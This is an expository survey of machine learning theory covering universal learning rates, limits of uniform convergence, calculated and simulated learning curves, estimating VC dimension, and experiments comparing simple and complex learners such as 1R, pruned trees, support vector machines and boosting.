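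A class has an exponential rate exactly when the learner can always bring the following game to an end. In each round, an opponent names a point, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong, which is allowed only if some rule in the class agrees with all the labels so far. With real thresholds, the opponent can always name a point between the highest point labelled no and the lowest labelled yes, so the game can go on for ever. With whole-number thresholds, the learner can guess no until it is first wrong. Only finitely many thresholds then remain, so the game must end. Bousquet and colleagues state the condition for an exponential rate as the absence of an infinite Littlestone tree, which is a branching diagram of the possible games.

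A second game separates the linear rate from the arbitrarily slow one. In round k the opponent names k points, and the learner names a labelling of them that it predicts will not occur. The opponent can continue only by declaring that labelling. If d is finite, the learner wins by round d + 1 at the latest, because some labelling of d + 1 points is impossible. The learner can also win when d is infinite, if the declared labels eventually rule out a labelling of the opponent's next points. If the opponent can continue forever, the best rate is arbitrarily slow.

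For some classes, the VC dimension still sets the constant in the error rate. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi, who found, for every d, a class of VC dimension d on which every learner has some distribution that keeps its error above nearly d/(2n) for infinitely many n. For noisy labels, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke, 2026) proves that there are four possible rates for the excess error over the best rule. Three are those that Hanneke and Xu found for empirical risk minimisation, and the fourth is e^(−o(n)), which is slightly slower than exponential.

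### When uniform convergence fails

Many of the bounds above, including those based on margins, rely on uniform convergence over some set of rules. Someone who knows the distribution and the algorithm could shrink this set to the rules that the algorithm outputs on typical samples. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where even this smallest set gives a useless bound, although every rule in it has a very small true error.

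Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a short part that reveals the label and a long part of D random numbers unrelated to the label. The learner sees m examples, with D much larger than m, and takes one step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. Its weights on the long part are then the sum of the long parts of the training examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label.

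The classifier's output on an example is the sum of an informative part and a random part. The informative part contributes 4 towards the correct answer. On a new example, the random part averages close to zero, with a typical size of about 1 if D = 1,000m, so the total has the wrong sign in fewer than one case in 10,000. On a training example, the random part of the input matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a total near 36.

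If we reverse the sign of all the random numbers in the training set and keep the labels, the informative part still contributes 4, but the random part contributes about −32. The total is near −28, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original, so whichever quarter of all samples we ignore, some sample and its reversal both remain. The rule learned from one has an error of about 100% on the other, although its true error is almost zero. The largest gap between sample error and true error in the set of rules is therefore nearly 1.

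This does not contradict the theorem that a finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence, because here the VC dimension is more than 1,000 times the number of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter also observed the effect in a trained network. They placed two classes of points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They conjecture that the decision boundaries of trained networks are simple on a large scale, with small distortions around the training points.

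They found a related problem in bounds based on the size of the weights. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while two such bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data thus cut the error by more than half but made the bounds at least about 4.8 times as large. The problem was less severe when the networks trained on larger batches.

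The impossibility proof applies only to two-sided bounds, which require that training error be neither much lower nor much higher than true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limit. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that the proof relies on a rule with low true error but high error on an unlucky sample, which is not a concern. A learner only needs protection from bad rules that fit the sample well. If the learner's error approaches the best possible value, some set of its typical outputs always satisfies a one-sided bound. But this does not explain why the learner succeeds, because finding the set requires already knowing that it does.

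Zhou and colleagues showed that a narrower form of uniform convergence can prove that learning succeeds. They studied linear regression with noisy labels, a few informative inputs and a very large number of irrelevant ones. The learner chooses the weights with the smallest norm, or overall length, among all those that fit the data exactly. It therefore fits the noise too, yet its error still approaches the lowest possible value. A bound can prove this if it covers only weights that have zero training error and are no larger than that norm. If it covers all weights up to that norm, it fails because the largest gap between training error and true error grows without limit. The second-sample proof for clean labels has the same form as the successful bound, because it limits only the chance that a bad rule fits every example.

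*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the positive result to general high-dimensional linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy's *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) instead applied uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned rule, such as one trained on the same inputs with the label noise removed, and then bounded the difference between the two.

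These replies leave classical margin bounds in some doubt. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) argues that such bounds may fail for much the same reason in very large models, and proves guarantees for nearly maximal margins without uniform convergence. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) explains that setting the training error to zero in an ordinary two-sided bound does not remove the bound's limitation. To avoid it, a proof must use the perfect fit from the start, as the proof of that paper's PAC-Bayes bound does.

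## Learning curves calculated and simulated for known targets

The theorems so far give upper limits on a learner's error, and the actual error may be far lower. Researchers can measure the difference if they choose the target and the distribution of examples themselves. They calculate or simulate the learning curve, which is the learner's average error as a function of the number of examples m, and compare it with the limit.

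Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, give three reasons to expect VC bounds to differ from learning curves for known targets. A VC bound must hold for the hardest target in the class, the hardest distribution, and every consistent learner. That includes a learner that always picks the worst rule that fits its data, which no sensible algorithm would do.

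### Averaging over targets

In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues replaced the hardest target with one drawn at random from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the class. The learner knows the prior and, as examples arrive, discards every rule that disagrees with them.

Suppose the remaining rules that answer yes at the next point have total probability p. The Bayes learner gives the more probable answer, so it errs with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. No learner makes fewer mistakes on average. The Gibbs learner draws one of the remaining rules at random, according to their probabilities, and uses its answer. The target is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the two rules disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). As with the nearest-neighbour rule, this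 is at most twice the lowest possible error.

The true label also carries information, 0.47 bits on average when p = 0.9 and a full bit when p = 0.5. Haussler and colleagues prove that the Gibbs learner's error is at most half the expected information in bits. This connects the average case to the VC dimension, which limits how many labellings the class can produce on m points. The average information in the labels, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. Thresholds on a line can label 1,000 points in 1,001 ways, so the labels carry less than 10 bits. A Gibbs learner that predicts all 1,000 labels in turn therefore makes fewer than five mistakes on average, whatever the prior.

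A more refined argument bounds the error after m examples by d/m for the Bayes learner and 2d/m for the Gibbs learner. Both bounds hold for every prior and every distribution.

The same method can handle a class with infinite VC dimension, such as the unions of any number of intervals. If the prior gives the unions of k intervals a total weight of 2^(−k), the weighted average of their VC dimensions is 4, and Haussler and colleagues show that this average acts as an effective VC dimension. For 1,000 examples, their formula limits the error to about 2%, but only if the target really comes from that prior.

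### Linear separators with random inputs

For a particular prior and distribution, the error can be well below these limits. A simple example is the class of lines through the centre of a circle, with points labelled yes on one side and no on the other. This class has d = 2. Suppose the target is a random line and the examples are random points on the circle. Two lines disagree on a share of points equal to the angle between them divided by 180°.

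Each example rules out some directions, and those that remain form an arc. After 99 examples, the arc is 3.6° wide on average, and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere in it. The Bayes learner makes the best prediction by using the middle of the arc, which is on average a quarter of the arc's width from the target, for an error of 0.5%. The Gibbs learner picks a random direction in the arc, which is on average a third of the width from the target, for an error of 0.67%. The consistent direction furthest from the target is on average three quarters of the width away, for an error of 1.5%. The general limits on error are about 2% for the Bayes learner and 4% for the Gibbs learner.

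In spaces with many dimensions the geometry is harder, and Haussler and colleagues used assumptions from statistical mechanics. With the target and the inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and m much larger than d, the error is about

- 0.44d/m for the Bayes learner
- 0.62d/m for the Gibbs learner.

For d = 50 and 1,000 examples, the errors are 2.2% and 3.1%, compared with upper bounds of 5% and 10%. The error falls in proportion to d/m, as in the worst case, but with a smaller constant.

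The explicit formulas for sample size are much further from these averages. Turmon and Fine note in *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks* that a standard VC formula gives a sample size of 68,000 when d = 50 and ε = 0.1, orders of magnitude more than practitioners need for such simple networks. That formula allows for noisy labels. Another formula they quote gives about 13,900 if the classifier fits its training data perfectly.

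Turmon and Fine then fixed the input distribution. They assumed that classifiers with similar weights make similar errors, so a region of similar weights counts roughly as one classifier. They estimated the size of these regions by simulating a linear classifier with evenly distributed inputs. By their estimate, 5.4d/ε examples are enough when the training error is zero. Comparing the figures for d = 50 and an error of 10% shows how much each pessimistic assumption increases the number of examples required.

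| Distribution of inputs | Learner | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any | any consistent rule | 13,900 |
| Even over a cube | any consistent rule | 2,700 |
| Even over a sphere | average consistent rule | 310 |
| Even over a sphere | best predictor | 220 |

The last two figures are rough, because they apply the formulas to samples only about five times as large as d. They also concern the average error, while the first two come with a high-probability guarantee. Even so, the fixed distribution and the ordinary learner each clearly and greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

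### When the error drops suddenly to zero

Some calculated curves have a different shape. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues started from the proof for finite classes, which treats every rule with a true error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. A more accurate count groups the rules by their true error e. If a group has Q rules, on average Q(1 − e)^m of them still fit after m examples. Whether any rules in a group survive depends on how large the group is and how fast examples eliminate its members. Physicists describe this kind of competition as one between entropy and energy.

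The main example is a linear classifier with N weights, each either 1 or −1. Classifiers that differ from the target in j weights all have the same error if the inputs have no preferred direction. With N = 100 and j = 15, there are about 2.5 × 10^17 such classifiers, each with an error of about 25%. On average, about 53,000 of them still fit the data after 100 examples, and about 10^−8 after 200.

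Rules closer to the target take longer to eliminate, but there are fewer of them. Only 100 rules differ from the target in a single weight, and each has an error of 6.4%. After 200 examples, the probability that any wrong rule survives is below 1 in 1,000, so the learner has almost certainly found the target exactly. The formula for finite classes gives about 1,130 as the number of examples needed to rule out an error of 6.4%.

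Haussler and colleagues prove that, when the number of weights is large, a consistent learner is almost certain to have zero error once it has more than 1.448 examples per weight. Their upper bound on the error falls smoothly to about 25% and then drops to zero. A less rigorous method from physics puts the drop at 1.245 examples per weight, which agrees with computer enumeration for up to 32 weights. If the weights could be any real number, there would always be rules very close to the target, and the error would fall gradually.

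The shape of the learning curve can also depend on the target. Consider a learner whose hypotheses are conjunctions that can require attributes but not forbid them, where each attribute is randomly present or absent in each input. If the target answers yes to every input, each example lacks about half the attributes and so eliminates every conjunction that requires any of those. With 1,000 attributes, about 10 examples leave only a few that the target could still require, and 20 almost always leave none. The VC bound, by contrast, requires a number of examples proportional to the number of attributes.

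If the target is false for every input, the error falls slowly. A conjunction of ten attributes is wrong on only one input in 1,024, so it usually remains consistent with hundreds of examples, and there are a great many such conjunctions. The class, its VC dimension and the distribution are the same for both targets.

This method gives much more accurate curves than the VC bound, but unlike the bound, it requires the user to know the distribution of inputs and count the rules at each level of error. It also covers only finite classes.

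### Simulated neural networks

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, looked for the same variety of curves in trained networks. They used four target functions:

- majority, where the answer is yes if more than half of 50 binary inputs are 1
- real-valued threshold, where the answer is yes if 50 numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 25
- majority-XOR, where the answer is yes if a 26th binary input disagrees with the majority of the other 25
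- threshold-XOR, the same task with a threshold on 25 real numbers in place of the majority.

For the first two targets, Cohn and Tesauro used networks with no hidden units, which are linear classifiers, and trained 20 of them at each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20. For the two XOR targets, they used networks with three hidden units and did 40 runs at each size from 40 to 1,000. Each run began with new random weights and new examples and continued until the network fitted all its training data. They discarded the runs that failed, which were 4% to 13% of the total, depending on the target, and tested each remaining network on 2,048 new examples.

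They then compared two formulas for the average error e. If the error falls exponentially, a graph of log e against m is a straight line. If it falls like 1/m, a graph of 1/e against m is a straight line. The table gives r², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line.

| Target | Exponential | 1/m | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.982 | lower | exponential |
| Real-valued threshold | 0.943 | 0.996 | 1/m |
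| Majority-XOR | 0.994 | 0.940 | exponential |
| Threshold-XOR | 0.959 | 0.997 | 1/m |

The results for majority-XOR were less certain. Part of its learning curve fell more slowly than an exponential, and a check against artificial data with the same amount of noise was inconclusive. Changing the learning rate, the initial weights or the size of the test set did not significantly affect any of the results.

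With real inputs, the error was within a small constant factor of a bound by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that is proportional to d/m. The bound of Blumer and colleagues was so much higher that it did not fit on the graph for the XOR targets. Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds may be more relevant to average performance than people had realised. They warned that the Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth bound is for an optimal learner, and that nobody knew whether the training method they used was optimal.

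With binary inputs, the networks did much better than either bound. Yet the linear classifiers had the same VC dimension, 51, for the majority function as for the real-valued threshold function, though the two tasks had different sets of inputs.

Statistical theories of the time predicted an exponential curve if the class had a gap, meaning that no rule had an error between zero and some positive value. In a longer paper, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) reported no evidence of a gap. There are finitely many linear rules on 50 binary inputs, so a gap exists, but it is tiny. Some linear rules differ from the majority function on just one of the 2^50 possible input patterns, so the gap could not affect an experiment with 500 examples.

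A more likely reason is that small errors in the weights matter less on binary inputs. Suppose that the weights should all be 1, but half of them are 4% too high and the other half 4% too low. On real inputs, this classifier gets about 1.3% of cases wrong, because many sums lie very close to the threshold. On binary inputs, the correct sum is always a whole number, so it is at least 0.5 away from a threshold of 25.5, and the classifier gets only about 4 cases in 100,000 wrong. If the weights are 2% off, the error halves on real inputs and falls to zero on binary inputs. Whole-number and real thresholds differ in the same way in the theory of universal rates.

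Gu and Takahashi (2000) gave another account of these exponential curves in *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?*. They treated learning as hypothesis testing, and their account applies to finite samples.

### Measuring the VC dimension by experiment

Mathematicians can calculate the VC dimension of simple classes, but not of many practical learners. *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) proposed estimating it by running the learner on artificial data. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) sets out the procedure.

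1. Generate 2n labelled examples and split them into two halves.
2. Reverse every label in the second half.
3. Train the learner on all 2n examples together.
4. Restore the original labels and record the difference between the error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat this many times at several values of n, and average the differences at each n.

Reversing the labels on the second half of the data makes the learner search for a rule that is right on the first half and wrong on the second, as originally labelled. The learner is therefore searching for the rule in the class with the largest difference in error between the halves. If the class shatters the 2n points, that difference is 100%. With more data the class can no longer fit every labelling, and the difference shrinks.

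Vapnik and colleagues derived a curve for this decline that depends only on the ratio r = n/d. It equals 1 when r is below 1/2, and otherwise it is

0.16 · (ln 2r + 1)/(r − 0.149) · (1 + √(1 + 1.2(r − 0.149)/(ln 2r + 1))).

The constants 0.16 and 1.2 were found numerically. For d = 50, the curve gives a difference of 72% at n = 50, 29% at n = 250 and 19% at n = 500. For d = 100, it gives 43% at n = 250. The estimate of d is the value whose curve best fits the measured differences.

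Linear classifiers with p inputs have a VC dimension of p + 1, and the procedure recovered this value however the experimenters generated the data. For a learner that searches only part of its class, the procedure gives an effective VC dimension. Vapnik conjectured that the usual training method for neural networks reaches only a limited part of the possible rules, which would make their effective dimension much smaller than their actual VC dimension. Haussler's numerical bias is based on the same idea.

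The estimate varies with the random samples. In *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, Shao, Cherkassky and Li (2000) reduced the resulting error by replacing the original uniform design with one that varied the number of repetitions and the spacing of the sample sizes. In their simulations, the estimates became more accurate, and using them to choose a model's complexity improved its predictions.

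McDonald and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the true dimension with high probability, so a user can put it into a VC bound after adding a small allowance. But the constants in their formula are so large that, if we know d is at most 50 and want to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 5 of it, the formula requires at least 20 million training runs. The procedure seems to need far fewer in practice.

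Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, point out that an effective dimension makes sense only if the true relation between error and sample size has the same algebraic form as the VC bound. They thought this assumption needed serious discussion, because the bound greatly overestimates the error. Cohn and Tesauro's experiments give a reason to doubt it too, since no choice of d turns a 1/m curve into an exponential one.

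### From known targets to real data

For all the learning curves above, the class contains a perfect rule and the labels are correct, so the error can fall to zero. On real data the curve usually levels off at some positive error. The calculated curves also require a prior and a distribution of inputs, and nobody knows either for a real task. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire prove that if the learner's prior is wrong, the upper bound on its total number of mistakes rises by an amount that depends on the distance between its prior and the true one. Calculating that amount also requires the true prior.

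Real curves can have other shapes too. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) finds evidence that many curves follow a power law or an exponential, but the power laws need not have the exponents of VC theory. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) notes that the error of models with a finite number of dimensions typically falls like 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and constructs a simple model whose error can fall like any power of n.

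*Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* (Bottou, 2014) avoids assumptions about the target by using only the data. It repeatedly splits 1,000 images of handwritten digits at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing. A neural network with 60,000 adjustable weights had a median error of 7.5% on the training half and 14% on the test half. Such a network can presumably produce every possible pattern of mistakes on 1,000 images, so the VC bound on its median test error is 125%.

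Bottou therefore tried to count only the patterns of mistakes that the trained networks actually made. A bound based on this count would match the measured error if there were 62 patterns, and would still be within a factor of two if there were 100 million. But each of 18,000 splits produced a different pattern, so there were too many to count directly. However, two patterns typically differed on only about 75 of the 1,000 images, compared with about 180 if the mistakes had been placed at random. By grouping similar patterns, Bottou obtained a bound within a factor of two of the test error. This bound needs no assumption about the target or the distribution, but it applies to one network on one set of images, and a new task would require thousands of new training runs.

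## Comparisons of simple and complex learners on real datasets

On a real task, nobody knows the target or the distribution of examples. Researchers can still compare learners by training them on part of a dataset and counting each one's mistakes on the rest. A learner with a small hypothesis class should predict better than one with a large class if estimation error is the main problem, and worse if approximation error matters more.

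### Rules that use one attribute

Restricting a rule to one attribute is a very strong exclusive bias. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) tested a program with this restriction, called 1R. 1R first divides numerical attributes into intervals. Nearly every interval must contain more than six examples of one class, because very narrow intervals could fit any labels. For each attribute, 1R then builds a rule that gives each value or interval the most common label among its training examples. It outputs the rule with the fewest training errors.

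Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading decision-tree learner, on 16 datasets, most of them from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Each learner trained on a random two thirds of a dataset and predicted the labels of the rest. Holte averaged the results over 25 such splits. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on seven of the datasets. The third column is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

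| Dataset | Examples | Most common label | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Hypothyroid | 3,163 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Glass | 214 | 35.5 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Soybean | 47 | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4 over all 16 datasets, and 3.1 points less accurate without the chess and soybean data. Differences in accuracy can make the two learners look more alike than they are. On the hypothyroid data, 1R is less than two points behind C4 but makes three times as many mistakes. On the breast cancer data, C4 is only 1.7 points more accurate than always giving the most common label, so there may be little that any learner could learn from them.

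On the chess data, nearly all of 1R's error is approximation error, which the VC dimension does not measure. Of the 36 attributes, 35 have two values and one has three, so 1R can output only 78 different rules, and its VC dimension is at most 6. With about 2,130 training examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that every rule's training error is within 4.3 percentage points of its true error. Yet even the rule that did best on the test examples got about 31% of them wrong.

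Holte also picked the best of 1R's candidate rules on the test set, to see how much the program could gain from better selection. These rules were on average 2.1 points less accurate than C4, or 0.28 points if the chess data are left out. The comparison favours 1R, because C4 had no access to the test set.

One reason for 1R's success is that C4 also needed few attributes. Its trees had an average maximum depth of 6.6 questions, but classifying a typical example took only 2.3. Holte judged that nine of the datasets were probably representative of natural problems. 1R did worst on the chess and soybean data, the two datasets that people had probably engineered to make learning easier. Holte also acknowledged that some real problems, such as predicting the structure of proteins, have no simple solution.

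### Pruning decision trees

A tree learner can also restrict itself after seeing the data, by growing a large tree and then pruning the branches that seem to fit only noise. Holte reports that when John Mingers compared pruning methods in 1989, the method that pruned most heavily gave the most accurate trees, and in four of five domains those trees had only two or three leaves.

Holte also reprints results by Wray Buntine and Tim Niblett, who compared four tree-growing programs on 12 datasets. The programs with smaller trees nearly always made fewer mistakes. On breast cancer data, trees averaging 6 leaves had an error rate of 27.2%, and trees averaging 25 leaves had 29.7%. However, the programs chose their questions in different ways, so poor questions may have made the trees both larger and less accurate.

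Schaffer (1993) argued in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* that pruning had succeeded because of the datasets researchers tested it on. Each of his training sets had 50 examples with five yes-or-no attributes, and a share of the labels was flipped at random. He compared always keeping the full tree with using cross-validation to decide how much to prune. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the examples and tests on the remaining tenth. Schaffer ran each experiment 25 times and counted the runs in which the two trees differed in accuracy.

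| Target | Labels flipped | Runs that differed | Won by pruning | Won by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 10% | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Parity of all five attributes | 10% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Parity of all five attributes | 25% | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| A random function | 20% | 12 | 1 | 11 |

The parity target is positive when an odd number of attributes are true, and only a large decision tree can represent it. Adding label noise did not make pruning more useful on this target.

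If the target is a random function, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, the labels of one kind of input give no information about the labels of any other. The best prediction for an input is the label it most often had in training, and merging it with other inputs can only do harm. The result also depends on how the attributes describe the examples. If one of the five attributes were replaced by the parity of all five, a tree could compute the parity target with one question, and pruning would help. Wolpert (1993) proved Schaffer's claims in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, but urged caution in interpreting some of the experiments.

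Pruning can also reduce accuracy on real data, and Schaffer reported that later work had found important cases of this in the UCI collection. According to Schaffer's *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, whether pruning helps depends on the amount of training data relative to the complexity of the target. For example, if the target needs a tree with fifty leaves and the learner has five examples, even an unpruned tree will have at most five leaves, which is already too few.

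This is consistent with VC bounds, even though the usual advice drawn from them is to use a smaller class when data are scarce. The bounds limit the gap between training error and true error, and the true error can be high even when the gap is small. As Schaffer points out, we can be more certain how a simple rule will perform without having any reason to expect it to perform better.

### Trees that fit the data equally well

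Pruning usually raises the training error, so pruning experiments mix the effects of a simpler tree and a worse fit. Two studies compared trees of different sizes that fit the training data equally well.

In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that made no mistakes on a training set. Their main target was a function of five yes-or-no attributes that is true when X, Y and Z are all true or when A and B are both true. The smallest tree that represents this target exactly has eight decision nodes. In each of 100 runs, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible inputs and tested on the other 12.

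On average, trees with five questions were more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six, so the smallest trees were not reliably the best. The error rose steadily from seven questions to sixteen, then fell again for the largest trees. This pattern resembles what researchers now call double descent in neural networks.

When Murphy and Pazzani picked two consistent trees of different sizes at random, the smaller one was still more often the more accurate. This may be partly because a larger share of the smaller trees were entirely correct. An average run had 377 consistent trees with eight questions, of which about 5% were entirely correct, and 5,069 with thirteen questions, of which about 1% were. But when the smallest consistent tree had six questions, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time.

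For two simpler targets, a single attribute and a conjunction of two, the smallest trees were the most accurate. Murphy and Pazzani's method could handle only tiny real datasets, and they tried two. On 24 cases about fitting contact lenses, the smallest trees were not always best, but on 277 cases about landing the space shuttle, error rose with tree size. They concluded that a learner with no knowledge of the target should still prefer simple trees.

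Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, enlarged decision trees without changing their predictions on the training data. His program, C4.5X, starts from a tree grown by C4.5 and looks for regions that contain no training examples.

In Webb's illustration, all three examples with attribute A at or below 5 are positive, and C4.5 labels that whole region positive. None of those three has a value of attribute B above 5, and all five examples that do are negative. Webb's program scores the evidence for a label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where P of the T relevant examples have that label. For the part of the region where B is above 5, the three examples with low A give positive a score of 4/5, and the five with high B give negative a score of 6/7. The program therefore adds a branch that labels that part negative.

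Webb tested the program on 13 UCI datasets, with 100 random splits of each into 80% training and 20% test data. The larger trees had about 50% more nodes in most cases, and their average accuracy was higher on 12 of the 13 datasets, whether or not C4.5 had pruned the trees first. The gains were small, the largest being from 72.8% to 74.4% on the Cleveland heart disease data. Of 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain and two a significant loss, both on the hypothyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%.

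These results count against the idea that the simpler of two equally good fits will predict better. They are weaker evidence against restriction, because a learner overfits by searching many rules for one that happens to match the noise, and C4.5X's new branches cover no training examples, so they cannot improve the match. Webb did not reject pruning. On eight of the 13 datasets, the best order was to prune a tree first and then add the new branches.

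### Recognising handwritten digits

Early experiments on digit recognition varied the strength of the bias more directly. For *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (1992), Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained classifiers on 600 images of 16 × 16 pixels and tested them on 600 more. A linear classifier for these images has 257 weights, one for each pixel and one constant, so its VC dimension is 257.

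They reduced its capacity with weight decay, which adds γ times the squared length of the weights to the quantity that training minimises. To estimate the remaining capacity, they used the formula

h′ = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ),

where the λᵢ measure how much the training images vary in each of 257 independent directions. A direction with a large λᵢ counts as nearly one full weight, and a direction with λᵢ far below γ counts as almost nothing. At the best value of γ, the capacity was a third of 257. The training error was higher than before, but the test error had halved.

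Guyon and colleagues also calculated the VC bound on the error for each γ, using h′ as the VC dimension. The bound and the test error were lowest at the same γ. The researchers had to rescale the bound to fit it on their graph, so it could be used to choose the best capacity but not to predict the size of the error.

They then added the products of pairs of pixels as inputs, which raised the number of weights to 66,049. They also blurred the images, which makes weight decay more effective. The table gives the test errors.

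| Treatment | Linear classifier | With products of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no weight decay | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Best weight decay | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Best weight decay, slight blurring | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Best weight decay, heavy blurring | 4.3% | 1.3% |

Even with almost no weight decay, the classifier with 66,049 weights made fewer errors than the best linear one, although it had over a hundred weights for every training example. Excluding the products therefore reduced accuracy overall. With the best weight decay and blurring, the larger classifier had an effective capacity of 196, below the 257 of the plain linear classifier. The smallest differences in the table mean little, since 0.8% of 600 images is about five mistakes.

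In *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), Cortes and Vapnik used a larger set of digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 for training and 2,000 for testing. A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest margin, allowing for some errors. Cortes and Vapnik used polynomial boundaries in the 256 pixel values, with degrees from 1 to 7. They trained one classifier for each digit and combined the outputs of all ten to classify each image.

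| Degree | Number of features | Average support vectors | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 3 | about 10⁶ | 148 | 4.4% |
| 4 | about 10⁹ | 165 | 4.3% |
| 5 | about 10¹² | 175 | 4.3% |
| 6 | about 10¹⁴ | 185 | 4.2% |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

From degree 2 to degree 7, the number of features grew by a factor of about 300 billion, while the error stayed between 4.2% and 4.7%. The linear classifier had by far the smallest class and the highest error of the polynomial classifiers, and it misclassified an average of 34 training images per digit. For comparison, decision trees had errors of 16% and 17%, the best two-layer neural network 6.6%, a five-layer network designed for the task 5.1%, and people 2.5%.

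A VC bound based on the number of features is vacuous from degree 2 onwards, because there are more features than training examples. The number of support vectors gives a much better bound. Support vectors are the training examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. If we removed any other example and trained again, the boundary would stay the same and would still classify that example correctly. Leaving out each example in turn can therefore produce at most as many errors as there are support vectors.

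The expected error of a classifier is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. For polynomials of degree 7, the observed average of 190 support vectors and 7,300 training examples give an estimated bound of 2.6%. Each one-digit classifier had a test error of at most 1.5%. The support vectors are in effect a compressed sample, and their number barely changed as the function class grew.

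Cortes and Vapnik also trained a fourth-degree classifier with more than 100 million free parameters on 60,000 larger images, and its test error was 1.1%. Unlike the neural networks designed for digits, it had no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, so scrambling the pixels in the same way in every image would not have changed its test error.

### Boosting and its margins

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains a sequence of simple rules, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and outputs a weighted vote of the rules. The VC dimension of the class of possible votes grows with the number of rules, so VC theory suggests that training many rules should lead to overfitting.

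In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Robert Schapire, Yoav Freund and colleagues showed that this often does not happen. They boosted C4.5 trees on a dataset of printed letters, with 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%.

| Trees in the vote | Training error | Test error | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.52 |
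| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0.55 |

The test error fell by more than half after the training error had reached zero, although the trees in the final vote contained more than two million nodes in total. An example's margin is the weighted share of votes for the correct letter minus the largest share for any other letter. Margins kept growing because AdaBoost continued to concentrate on the examples where they were smallest. Schapire and colleagues proved a bound on the test error that depends on the margins, the number of examples and the VC dimension of the individual trees, but not on how many trees vote.

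In 1999, Leo Breiman challenged the explanation that boosting generalises well because it produces large margins. He compared AdaBoost with arc-gv, a version of boosting that maximises the smallest margin, and limited the trees in both to the same number of leaves. Arc-gv achieved larger margins but had a higher test error.

Lev Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, reproduced Breiman's result and found a flaw in the comparison. The trees that arc-gv built had the same number of leaves as AdaBoost's but were deeper, so the individual rules were more complex. When they replaced the trees with one-question rules, which cannot become deeper, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most examples. The margin explanation therefore survived, but it has to take account of all the margins and of the complexity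 of the individual rules. The VC dimension remains a relevant measure of that complexity, even though it is a poor guide to the vote as a whole.

### Tabular benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

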